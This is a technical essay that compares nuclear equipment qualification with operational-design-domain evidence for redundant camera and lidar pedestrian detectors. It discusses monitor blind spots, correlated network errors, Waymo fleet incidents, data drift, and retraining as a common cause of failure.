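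In the drone tests, the ODD monitor relied on satellite positioning, motion sensors and a terrain map, none of which the person detector used. The out-of-distribution detector read the same camera frames as the person detector and compared them with the person detector's training data. On the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to simulate blur. Height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so the ODD monitor detected no violation. The brightness, saturation and contrast of the images hardly changed either. Only the edge count revealed the fault, measuring at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 in the other flights. The team had developed these four image measures after interviewing perception experts. Without the edge count, the tape could have blinded the person detector without triggering either monitor.

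Dario and colleagues observed the problem in the model-scope monitor, which examines values just before the network's output. On clean images it caught about 20% of the detector's errors. With strong noise added, the detector failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those failures, because the noise also degraded the values it examined. The out-of-distribution detector, which looked at the images themselves, rejected every image with that much noise. But when the images were altered to simulate frosted glass at medium severity, 39% of them caused errors, and the out-of-distribution detector caught less than a sixth of those.

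Sharing training data is harder to avoid, because an out-of-distribution detector needs that data to define what counts as familiar. The detector may correctly flag a scene unlike anything in the recordings, but if the recordings contain a few badly labelled scenes at dusk, both pedestrian networks may learn from the bad labels and the detector will treat dusk as familiar. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison partly because a learned monitor would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

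In the drone tests, the detector and both monitors also depended on the same onboard computer. Torens and colleagues deliberately left independent hardware out of their demonstration, but they note that certification guidance asks for independence between such protections.

A monitor that supervises both channels can also disable both by mistake. If it wrongly reports fog, the vehicle loses its camera and lidar channels on the same demand, although both would have worked. The fallback must handle every false alarm as well as every real exit from the ODD. At the rates in the runway study, that would be nearly one image in three. A maker could reduce this by giving each channel its own ODD and monitor, using sensors that the other channel does not need.

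### How far a margin helps

EQ also draws boundaries by convention. Its distinction between harsh and mild environments depends on judgement, and qualification is useful even though the suggested temperature margin of 15°F could as defensibly have been 14°F or 16°F. The designer of an ODD can likewise test the channels over a wider domain than the one in which the vehicle may drive, so that small errors about the boundary do not matter.

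Testing beyond the permitted conditions works well for vague words. If the vehicle may drive in rain of up to 5 mm/h and the maker has tested it at every level up to 10 mm/h, two engineers can disagree about where light rain ends, and both of their limits will be within the tested range. Categories need a slightly different method, in which testers include roads that might or might not be urban and the permitted map leaves them out.

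The drone, by contrast, could fly at up to 100 metres, but its network's ODD covered only 20 to 50 metres. The drone could therefore leave that ODD during permitted flight, including in the last 20 metres of a descent, and safety depended on the monitor and the pilot noticing. Giving the component a wider domain avoids that dependence but requires more training and testing.

A margin can cover the error in a vehicle's measurement of a condition if the error is small and well understood. Suppose a rain sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm/h. If the vehicle stops when the reading exceeds 5 mm/h and has been tested in rain up to 8 mm/h, in true rain of 8 mm/h the sensor would read 5 or less about one time in 740. This calculation does not cover a blocked sensor, which might indicate a dry road in a storm. A margin also doesn't help with a condition that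 the vehicle doesn't measure. EQ largely avoids this problem because engineers calculate the accident conditions once, during design, and a qualified pump does not have to detect steam to survive it.

A margin does least to address mismatches between the human description of the domain and the network's behavior. It helps only if the network gets worse as conditions move further along a listed scale, as the person detector apparently did with height. In the runway study, the error rates were 19.6% inside the approach cone and 22.4% outside it, so moving the boundary a little would probably have changed the error rate very little. Extra tests in heavier rain would not have revealed that a network can mistake street art for a bus.

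Testers could still learn from cases on both sides of a proposed limit. If the failure rate rises sharply outside the limit, the limit reflects a real weakness, and excluding those conditions is worthwhile. If the rate barely changes, the limit may have a legal or practical purpose, but it does not protect the network. For redundant channels, the relevant rate is that of joint failure, because a height limit might help a camera but make no difference to a lidar. Torens and colleagues and Dario and colleagues each tested a single detector, so their results cannot show whether two channels fail together more often outside an ODD boundary than inside it.

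## Joint failures inside the domain

Even if the ODD is exact, the monitor never errs, and the vehicle never drives in excluded conditions, the camera and lidar networks can still miss the same pedestrian. Conditions inside the domain vary from day to day, and the two networks may be weak in the same ones.

### Shifts that cross no boundary

In-domain shifts can arise in at least four ways, and engineers can predict the effects of some more easily than others.

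The simplest cause is a change in how often the listed conditions occur. In the weather example without fog, rain made up about 9% of demands. If a wet winter raises that share to 30%, each channel fails about 2.5 times as often and joint failures become 3.2 times as common, although neither network has become worse. An engineer who had measured joint failures separately in clear weather and in rain could have calculated this increase before the winter.

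A subgroup that the ODD doesn't mention is harder to anticipate. An ODD that specifies dry roads, daylight and low speeds may not restrict the mix of road users. In the recordings that Cao and colleagues analysed, the camera and lidar detectors jointly missed 23.0% of labelled cars but 46.0% of bicycles. At those rates, they would jointly miss about 24% of objects on a street where 5% are bicycles and the rest are cars. During a cycling event with equal numbers of each, they would jointly miss over 34%, even though conditions would still be within the ODD.

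Ordinary conditions can also occur in unusual combinations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* explains that low sun can cause glare in a camera, and that a film of water on asphalt absorbs laser energy, so a lidar receives fewer reflections from the ground. An ODD might permit both low sun and wet roads. A tester who tried each condition separately could conclude that one sensor always works well when the other is impaired. But after a late-afternoon shower, both sensors can lose information at once. Lost ground reflections don't necessarily hide a person, so a tester would have to measure how many more pedestrians both networks miss when the two conditions coincide.

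In the remaining case, the surroundings stay the same and a fault changes what the networks receive. The same fault taxonomy lists mud, dirt and insects on protective covers as a problem for cameras, lidars and radars. Vibration can also loosen camera and lidar mountings. A lorry that sprays dirty water over the front of a vehicle could therefore degrade both channels within a second, even on a road that fully satisfies the ODD. The taxonomy comes with software that adds 94 types of simulated fault to recorded sensor data, at four severity levels. Its published examples show what the altered data look like, but they do not measure how well detectors perform on them.

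### What a camera and a lidar miss together

Cao and colleagues' data also show how much restricting the domain reduces joint misses, because they recorded the distance to each of the 187,544 labelled objects. They counted an object as found if a detector's box overlapped the labelled box sufficiently when viewed from above. The "Both miss" column gives their figures, and the other percentages and the correlations are calculated from their results.

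| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| **All distances** | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Over all distances, the two detectors missed the same object nearly 1.5 times as often as independent detectors would have. Counting only objects within 10 metres cuts joint misses to a sixth and each detector's own misses to between a third and two fifths. This is the benefit that the weather example predicted for a domain that excludes the hardest conditions. A manufacturer can't keep distant pedestrians out of view, but it can limit the vehicle's speed, which shortens the distance at which detection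 is urgent. A vehicle that travels at 20 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops within seven metres.

The misses remain correlated even at short range. When the camera detector misses an object within 10 metres, the lidar detector also misses it 28% of the time, compared with 16% for all objects within that distance. A correlation of 0.16 is smaller than 0.40 but would still be large in a safety argument. Two channels with that correlation that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together about 160 times in a million demands, compared with once if their failures were independent.

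Some of the overall correlation arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors, but this effect, calculated from the percentages, accounts for only about a quarter of the excess over independence. The rest is present among objects at similar distances, so an ODD that specified distance precisely would leave most of the excess in place.

Adding the camera detector reduced the lidar detector's misses by 22% overall. Within 10 metres, the camera detector found two thirds of the objects that the lidar detector missed, but beyond 50 metres it found only 6% of them. Redundancy therefore helps more in some parts of the domain than in others, and the overall figure is a poor estimate of the benefit at either range.

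Like the pedestrian miss rates in the first section, these percentages do not describe any vehicle on the road, partly because the labels include distant and hidden objects. Cao and colleagues also used a pair of research detectors with publicly released parameters, and joint misses fell when they substituted stronger camera detectors. The percentages also depend on the thresholds, because an object counts as missed if a detector places its box too far to one side. A missed object may not lead to an accident, since it may be a parked car across the street, and a vehicle usually has many chances to detect an object as it approaches. The team did not count false alarms.

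### Why the worst case does not cover the rest

EQ's worst-case test relies on ranking conditions by severity. The nearest equivalent for a detector would be to test it on the closest and most distant objects in its domain and assume that it behaves as expected on objects in between. In the table, joint misses rise steadily with distance, so distance looks like a usable scale of severity, but only on average.

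Cao and colleagues found that when a nearby traffic cone returned fewer than five laser reflections, usually only the camera detector found it. The lidar detector missed at least two thirds of such cones. Among trucks and other large objects more than 50 metres away, with between five and 20 reflections, the lidar detector found at least 58%. A tester who used distance as the measure of severity, and saw that the lidar handled distant trucks, would wrongly expect it to handle nearby cones.

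The camera's contribution doesn't rise or fall steadily with distance either. The share of objects that only the camera detector found was 10.4% within 10 metres, 11.3% between 10 and 30 metres, and 3.8% beyond 50 metres. Cao and colleagues explain that between 10 and 30 metres a small object returns few laser pulses but still fills enough of the image for a camera to recognise it. Designers usually regard lidar as the main sensor in that band. The peak is slight, and the team could check it in only one of their three datasets, so it is weaker evidence than the results for cones and trucks. It still shows that tests at both ends of a range can underestimate how much a vehicle depends on one channel in the middle.

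The team trained a classifier to predict which detectors would find an object, given its distance, direction, number of laser reflections, visibility, type and size. They then measured each property's influence using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The number of reflections had the most influence within 10 metres, object type between 10 and 30 metres, size between 30 and 50 metres, and distance beyond 50 metres. An engineer who ranked test cases by only one of these properties would therefore be using the wrong one in part of the domain.

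Objects that were both distant and sparsely covered by laser pulses were also harder to detect than the separate effects of distance and sparse coverage would suggest. In the classifier, this interaction had almost twice as much influence as the object's direction alone. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few reflections, compared with 31% of all objects. Checking one factor at a time would not reveal this interaction, as with the drone detector's combinations of conditions.

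Failures were also hardest to predict in the interior. Cao and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each distance band and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.91 within 10 metres, where most objects were easy to detect, and 0.89 beyond 50 metres, where most were hopeless. In the two middle bands it was 0.67 and 0.64. The classifiers there often couldn't predict which detector would fail, even with the properties of every object available.

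Whether an object was in front of or behind the vehicle also affected detection, but most ODDs would not include this factor. The lidar detector found 7 percentage points more of the objects in front of the vehicle than the camera detector did, and 20 points more of those behind it. The team suspects that the rear camera's wider lens caused the larger gap. Describing the weather and the road would not reveal this weakness, even though any ODD that allows reversing includes the area behind the vehicle.

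All of this evidence concerns geometry. The properties did not include light or weather, because these are usually the same for every object in a scene and cannot explain why a camera found one pedestrian in a rainy image and missed another. These data don't show whether a detector that works in heavy rain also works in drizzle.

### How closely the errors of networks coincide

Before Cao and colleagues' study, much of the evidence on correlated network errors came from small image tasks. In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Changing the networks' architecture or the method of choosing their starting parameters made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data reduced the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, and from about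 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs.

The team also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how certain the two networks were about them. In the most certain group the correlation was 0.99 or 1.0 on both tasks, which means that when one network made an error, the other nearly always did too. In the least certain group it was between 0.23 and 0.45. There were presumably few errors in the most certain group, and some may reflect mistakes in the labels, since two networks that confidently contradict a label might both be right. Still, a maker who relied on a monitor to reject uncertain images would remove mainly the errors that the networks were least likely to share.

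These networks had only two or three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied larger models from the perspective of insurers, who want to know whether many customers' systems could fail at once. They adapted eight language models, with between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, to classify financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The original models came from several companies and research groups, but their errors were widely correlated. The team attributes this to their shared design, because all eight are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The eight also learned the task from the same examples, and some sentences may be ambiguous, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

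Li and colleagues found more diversity among image classifiers. Two convolutional networks made similar errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of models that worked very differently, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. This suggests that using a different method can reduce shared errors more than using a different version of the same method. However, the team trained the image models on only 2,000 pictures and didn't try to make them accurate. An inaccurate second channel can catch few of the first channel's errors, even if the two channels' errors are nearly independent.

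In another experiment, eight otherwise identical models predicted house prices, each with a different input removed. Their errors remained moderately to strongly correlated. Giving two channels slightly different inputs is therefore unlikely to make them very independent if they share most of the useful information.

Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar detectors are the better evidence that diversity can work, since both were strong research models and the two sensors measure different things. Their correlation of 0.40 is lower than any in Gottschalk and colleagues' comparison, but the tasks are too different to rank the results directly. A weakness of the image and object recognition studies is that the components failed often. Even the better letter classifiers were wrong on about 9% of cases. Safety engineers need the correlation among failures that happen once in 1,000 demands or less,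 which could be higher or lower. If training removes the errors peculiar to one network and leaves the cases that are hard for any network, the correlation would rise as the networks improve.

### One cause, hundreds of robotaxis

Incidents on public roads offer a different kind of evidence, because hundreds of vehicles with the same software can meet the same condition on the same day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area at the end of 2025 (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

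Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its vehicles treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they proceed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports the company's statement that its vehicles successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed replies. Vehicles waited in the road and added to the congestion.

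This was the simplest type of in-domain shift, in which a familiar condition became much more common. The effect was disproportionately large because the vehicles depended on one group of people. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 20 requests a minute, hardly any vehicle waits. If requests slightly more than double, to 45 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute and reaches 300 vehicles after an hour. Any shared service with limited capacity behaves in roughly this way. Testing one vehicle at one dark intersection, however often, would not reveal the problem.

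The company's account and the public record differ in emphasis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, and describes the company's own delays as a contributing factor. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor told the chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. The company had therefore chosen to keep operating during the outage until its vehicles were already causing trouble.

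GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day and about 60 vehicles that people had to move by hand. The figures come from public hearings, but the summary reports them secondhand. Comparing the stops with the 7,000 successful crossings would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops may have had other causes.

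Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it gives the vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, which would provide redundancy for the shared service.

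A later incident had a different cause. According to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), robotaxis idled in holiday gridlock in July 2026 until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. A traffic jam and a partly charged battery are both ordinary, but a long enough jam drains every vehicle caught in it, even if no learned component makes a mistake.

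In November 2026, several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily paused its San Francisco service (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Before the next storms arrived five days later, the company stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m. and set no date for its return (Barmann 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). In effect, Waymo had excluded a condition from its domain after the fleet had failed in it. The second pause also relied on a weather forecast, an ODD monitor that shares no sensors with the vehicles and gives hours of warning, though a substation fire can't be forecast in the same way.

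### A fleet of copies is not a set of channels

Hundreds of robotaxis running identical software provide no redundancy for one another. Redundant channels respond to the same demand, and one success is enough to keep people safe. Each robotaxi faces its own demands, and only the channels inside it can protect it. If one stalls in front of a fire engine, a working robotaxi three streets away cannot clear the road.

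Identical copies change how failures are distributed over time. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each stall on one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, about one vehicle stalls each day and a tow truck removes it. If every stall has the same cause, no vehicles stall for 999 days and then all 1,000 stall together. Only the second case can block a city's ambulances, but the average is one stall a day in both, so a failure rate per vehicle or per million miles does not distinguish between them.

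Recall records show this uniformity. When Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles for an earlier software defect, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, listed the estimated share with the defect as 100%. The figure for a mechanical part can often be much lower, because only some units have the flaw. EQ relies on uniformity to extend the result of one successful test to every unit of a design. For software, the same reasoning extends a failure in one copy to all the others.

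The school-bus recall shows how much an engineer can learn from such a case about redundancy inside a vehicle. US drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. Stopped school buses are common on streets where robotaxis operate, but an ODD that lists road types, light and weather does not distinguish them from other stationary vehicles. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles drove past several stopped school buses. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents in that school year.

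NHTSA began an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports. It covered every vehicle with the same driving system, not just those that had passed a bus, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimated that there were 2,000. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Waymo notified NHTSA on 10 December of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* identifies the affected software as every release from 20 August until the 5 November release. The fault was therefore present for 11 weeks in every vehicle that ran those releases. The affected period began with an update, which may have introduced the fault.

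Twenty incidents in one city are more like 20 observations of one design in one type of situation than 20 independent pieces of evidence about the software, much as several images of one drone's intrusion count as a single intrusion. They show that the weakness exists in permitted conditions and that more vehicles of the same kind would not have compensated for it. They don't give the probability that a camera network and a lidar network fail on the same demand, because public records of this sort describe what the vehicle did and seldom what each channel detected.

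According to the recall report, no collisions occurred and the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the vehicles passed the buses. Manufacturers submit these reports, so this is Waymo's own assessment. The statement about the sensors also does not establish where the mistake arose. If a network misread the flashing lights or the extended stop arm, a second network with different training might have caught the error. But if the vehicle recognised the bus correctly and later software still made it drive on, even a detector with fully independent errors would not have helped.

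## Ageing equipment, drifting conditions and retrained models

A cable can pass a steam test when it is new and fail after 30 years beside a hot pipe. If every channel uses the same kind of cable, all of them weaken at roughly the same rate, so ageing can also be a common cause of failure. Testers therefore age the sample before simulating the accident. If they can't practicably age it to its end-of-life condition, the Code of Federal Regulations lets them age it to a shorter "designated life". The plant operator must then replace or refurbish the installed item when that life ends, unless further evidence shows that it will last longer.

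### Forty years in an oven

Testers can't wait 40 years for a sample, so they heat it. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that make insulation brittle, and engineers usually calculate by how much with the Arrhenius relation. They heat samples at several temperatures and record how long each takes to reach an agreed endpoint, such as losing half of the stretch it could originally take before breaking. These times yield the activation energy *E*, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to temperature. With temperatures in kelvin and *k* for Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), the formula is

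$$t_{\text{service}} = t_{\text{oven}} \times \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{service}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{oven}}}\right)\right]$$

*Addressing Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment (EMDA) Knowledge Gaps* (Fifield, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a report for the NRC, lists the values from seven cable qualification reports. For one rubber-insulated cable, the activation energy was 1.14 electronvolts and the testers heated samples to 155°C for 60 days. If the cable runs at 90°C in service, as some of the reports assumed, the exponential is about 252, so 60 days of heating represent 41 years in the plant.

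The result depends heavily on the service temperature, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| Service temperature | Service life that 60 days at 155°C represent |
|---|---|
| 97°C | 21 years |
| 90°C | 41 years |
| 80°C | 116 years |
| 50°C | About 3,800 years |

No engineer would claim the last figure, because the formula holds only while the same reaction controls the ageing at both temperatures, and that assumption becomes less safe with further extrapolation. Fifield and colleagues describe an insulation whose activation energy drops from 135 to 98 kilojoules per mole below 124°C. Using the higher value to predict its life at 48°C would overestimate it by a factor of about 14, so a cable predicted to last 40 years would reach its endpoint in less than three. Another insulation from the same family of plastics showed no such drop.

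Unexpectedly, some insulation becomes brittle faster at 50 to 60°C than at higher temperatures under the same radiation dose rate, so irradiating it hot in the laboratory would do less damage than conditions in the plant do.

The NRC conceded in 1984 that artificial ageing could not simulate every kind of degradation, and its slides for an international workshop on cable ageing list the possible fall in activation energy among the research gaps. *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations* (2026), from the Swedish energy research organisation Energiforsk, still describes the lifetime of plastic and rubber components as difficult to predict correctly.

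Other parts of the process are conservative. Fifield and colleagues cite measurements showing that radiation in plants was often at most a hundredth of the qualification value. They also report that many cables pass a simulated accident after losing most of their ability to stretch. These margins may well outweigh the errors in the ageing calculation, but they vary by material and location. Of 55 temperature monitors at one reactor, 54 read below the design value, but one read 7°C above it, a difference that would halve the qualified life of the rubber-insulated cable.

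### Extending a qualified life

Makers typically qualified cables for the 40 years of a US reactor's first licence. Operators have since extended many licences to 60 years, and some want 80. They have mostly justified keeping the cables through reanalysis, which replaces cautious assumptions in the original calculation with better data. *X.E1 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, a copy of NRC guidance published by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, describes the procedure. If plant records show that the cable above ran at 80°C instead of 90°C, its calculated life nearly triples without a new test. The operator must keep the original margins. If reanalysis does not give enough extra life, the operator must refurbish, replace or requalify the item before its current qualified life ends.

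One way to requalify it is to remove an old sample from the plant, age it further and put it through the simulated accident. Operators can also monitor the condition of installed equipment. The guidance calls for inspections of accessible cables and similar items at least every ten years, mainly to find hot or highly radioactive spots that the design calculations missed. Fifield and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, condition-based qualification. Engineers find a property that changes steadily as the cable ages, establish how far it can change before the cable fails the accident test, and then measure it in the plant. Fifield and colleagues add that no single measurement works for every type of cable.

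These methods depend on having old equipment to examine. An NRC research programme artificially aged three common types of cable to the equivalent of 20, 40 and 60 years, and also obtained naturally aged cables of the same types. Examining a cable that has spent 30 years in a plant gives direct evidence of how 30 years there affect it.

### The network keeps, the world changes

A neural network's inputs change over time, even though its parameters don't age as equipment does. The National Academies call roads an open world, in which a system will meet new kinds of vehicle and other novelties even inside its ODD. Suppose a city starts allowing electric scooters on its roads, and both networks were trained on drives recorded there before the change. Every condition in the ODD still holds, but the evidence for both channels is out of date.

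Testers can't pre-age a network for a city's future conditions. They can darken images or add simulated dirt, but these methods cover only the changes they expect. The best substitute is a time-split test, in which engineers train a model only on data up to a past date and test it on later data.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) ran such tests in *Drift Happens* on 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. Each model classified the sitter as male or female. They trained 12 networks on the portraits and added a simple classifier to nine others already trained on large general image collections. They trained each model on all portraits up to a cutoff, tested it on held-out portraits from the cutoff period and on later ones, and repeated this for successive cutoffs.

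All 21 models did worse on later portraits, by about 7 to 14 percentage points. The steadiest network lost 7.1 points, but it started at only 69.3% accuracy. Two convolutional networks, which build up features from small regions of the image, fell from about 92.8% to about 79%. A buyer who chose the model with the best score at the cutoff would have chosen one of the fastest to decline. Images of the face regions that most influenced the convolutional networks suggest that they lost accuracy because they relied on fine details, which change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality.

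Models also got worse at the study's two text tasks, predicting star ratings from product reviews and assigning scientific abstracts to subjects. On the abstracts, most lost only about three points on a 100-point ranking score. None of the tasks resembles pedestrian detection, and the portrait figures average over gaps of many years, so they don't give a yearly rate for a vehicle.

The results do show that models of very different design can decline over the same period. Redundancy depends on how often two models get the same portrait wrong, which the team did not count. The two convolutional networks' separate error rates rose from about 7.2% to 21%. If their errors had been independent throughout, both would have been wrong on 0.5% of portraits at first and on 4.4% later, more than eight times as many. Any positive correlation would make both figures higher. A shift that raises both channels'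 error rates therefore increases joint failure even if their errors are independent.

Language models show a similar pattern. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that their prediction error grows with the number of years between the training text and the test text, and grows faster when the test text is newer. Makers always face this harder case because they train models on past data for future use.

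*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit, an Israeli health provider, used to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care. One of its 48 inputs was the blood level of an enzyme called LDH. In March 2023 laboratories changed the test kit, and over the next 18 months the LDH values drifted away from those in the training data. Clalit's monitoring system detected the drift, which did not matter much because the model gave LDH little weight. But a second model that used the same laboratory values would have received the same drifting inputs. A vehicle maker could cause a similar shift by changing camera suppliers.

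The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites evidence that medical models can stay effective for more than a year after training before they gradually decline and need retraining. It also cites a study that built five models by different methods and found strong evidence of decline over time, which it attributed to changes in the data and in which variables mattered.

Accuracy may decline because newer cases are harder or because the model is slow to adapt to a change it could learn. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that the usual before-and-after accuracy figures cannot distinguish these causes, and that much of the reported loss reflects delay. Retraining would remove the delay, but if the newer cases are harder for any model, retraining both channels would leave much of the joint failure in place.

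### A retrained network is a new item

As a remedy, the National Academies recommend continuously detecting novelties, collecting training and verification data on them, and retraining. Each retraining replaces the component that the testers examined.

EQ's rule requires evidence for a replacement to come from an identical item, or from a similar one with a supporting analysis. A new cable of the same design is close enough to identical. Similarity is harder to show, even for cables. Fifield and colleagues cite tests in which one insulation containing a particular antioxidant suffered the same damage from a radiation dose at two different dose rates, while the damage to similar insulation without the antioxidant depended on the dose rate.

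A retrained network may have the same structure as its predecessor and share most of its training data, but no established analysis shows which of its responses have stayed the same. In the image experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, pairs of networks trained on the same data had errors with a correlation of about 0.7. If the errors of an old and a new version of a detector had the same correlation, and each version failed once in 1,000 demands, about three in ten of the new version's failures would be on demands that the old version handled correctly, and the old test record would be a poor guide to those failures.

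Medical regulators have a procedure for handling updates to learned models. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cost and time of approval had made updates infrequent and kept obsolete systems in use too long. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued final recommendations on predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes its intended updates and how it will test them, and seeks advance approval for both. This is close to EQ's "similar item with a supporting analysis", except that the maker plans the analysis before the item exists.

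Guidance for road vehicles and aircraft appears less specific. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that calls for a detailed and evolving set of safety cases, and recommend that a separate team gather the verification data. Neither recommendation specifies how much of the old evidence a maker may keep after retraining. EASA's aviation framework requires developers to trace a component's ODD to its data, and they would presumably have to repeat this for new data. The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 may add detail.

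### One update, two channels

Retraining can also introduce a new common cause of failure. Suppose the camera and lidar networks each fail on 1,000 demands in a million, independently, so both fail on one. The maker retrains both networks on new drives, which removes a fifth of each network's ordinary failures. But the labelling instructions for those drives left out people on electric scooters, so both networks learn to treat them as background. Scooter riders make up 100 demands in a million, and each retrained network now misses 90% of them.

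| Per million demands | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of each network | 1,000 | 890 |
| Joint failures | 1 | 82 |

Both networks pass their separate tests with better scores than before, but joint failures become about 80 times as common. If the maker sends the update to every vehicle at once, the joint failure rate rises across the fleet overnight. The numbers are invented, but a shared labelling mistake is enough to cause this kind of increase.

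Updating one channel at a time would give some protection. If the maker retrains only the camera network at first, the old lidar network still detects nearly all the scooter riders. In 100,000 demands, the two networks would disagree about nine riders whom the camera network missed, and an engineer who reviewed the disagreements could notice the pattern. If both networks had changed together, they would disagree about only two riders. Updating the channels separately delays improvements that the lidar network may need. A maker could shorten the delay by having separate teams label the data for each channel, though both teams could still misread the same instructions.

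### Should an ODD approval expire?

A regulator could copy qualified life by giving each ODD approval an end date. The strongest reason is that the approval would then expire even if no one had noticed a problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often check deployed models manually and sporadically, and that average scores can hide a decline in one group of patients. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* also supports the principle of an end date, since it concludes that the predictive value of test data should depend on its age.

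A maker could base the date on its own past drives. For each of several past years, it could train both channels on the drives recorded up to then, count their joint failures on the drives of each following year, and find how long the joint failure rate stays below the limit. This would be the closest thing to an Arrhenius calculation for a network. It would assume that roads will change about as quickly as they did in the past, much as an oven test assumes that the same reaction is at work at both temperatures.

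A cable's qualified life depends on heat and radiation that accumulate at a rate engineers can estimate, whereas a road may stay the same for years and then change on the day a new scooter law takes effect. An operator can replace an expired cable with a new one of the same design, and the original type test still applies. Reinstalling the same network after its ODD approval ends would achieve nothing, and a retrained network needs new evidence. If both channels' approvals end on the same day, the maker has a reason to replace them together.

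An expiring approval would therefore be a fair counterpart to qualified life only as an outer limit, with a different date for each channel. Retraining a network or fitting a new type of sensor should end the approval early, just as a change in materials can require hardware to be qualified again. Between those events, the maker could regularly test each channel on a newly labelled sample of recent drives, following the nuclear industry's move towards condition monitoring. After the scooter update, though, both networks would do better on that test than before, so the maker would have to run the two new versions on the same demands and count the ones that both missed.

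## What domain evidence must show to support a redundancy claim

Suppose the maker of the vehicle with camera and lidar networks asks a safety assessor for redundancy credit, permission to assume that the two networks together fail less often than the better one alone. The maker has to count joint failures, because good results from testing each network separately are not enough and it has no physical argument like the one behind EQ's steam test.

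### A limit in every cell

In the strongest version of the analogy, the maker divides the ODD into cells, such as "wet road, low sun, pedestrian within 30 metres". For each cell, it shows with stated confidence that both networks fail together less often than a fixed limit. If *w* is the share of demands that fall in a cell and *q* is the probability of joint failure there, the rate over the whole domain is

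$$P(\text{joint failure}) = \sum_c w_c\,q_c \;\le\; \max_c q_c$$

If every cell meets the limit, the whole domain does too, whatever the shares are, because an average can't exceed its largest value. A wet winter changes the shares but not *q*, so the result still holds. EQ's evidence has the same property.

In the weather example without fog, the two channels fail together on an average of 37 demands in a million, below the limit of 100 in a million. In rain, they fail together on 400 in a million. An assessor who checked only the average would approve a vehicle that exceeds the limit on any day when rain makes up more than about a quarter of its demands.

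### Dividing the domain

Engineers call a small, tightly specified part of an ODD a micro-ODD. Kaakai and colleagues describe the idea as divide and conquer, because it puts useful bounds on the parameters that matter for safety.

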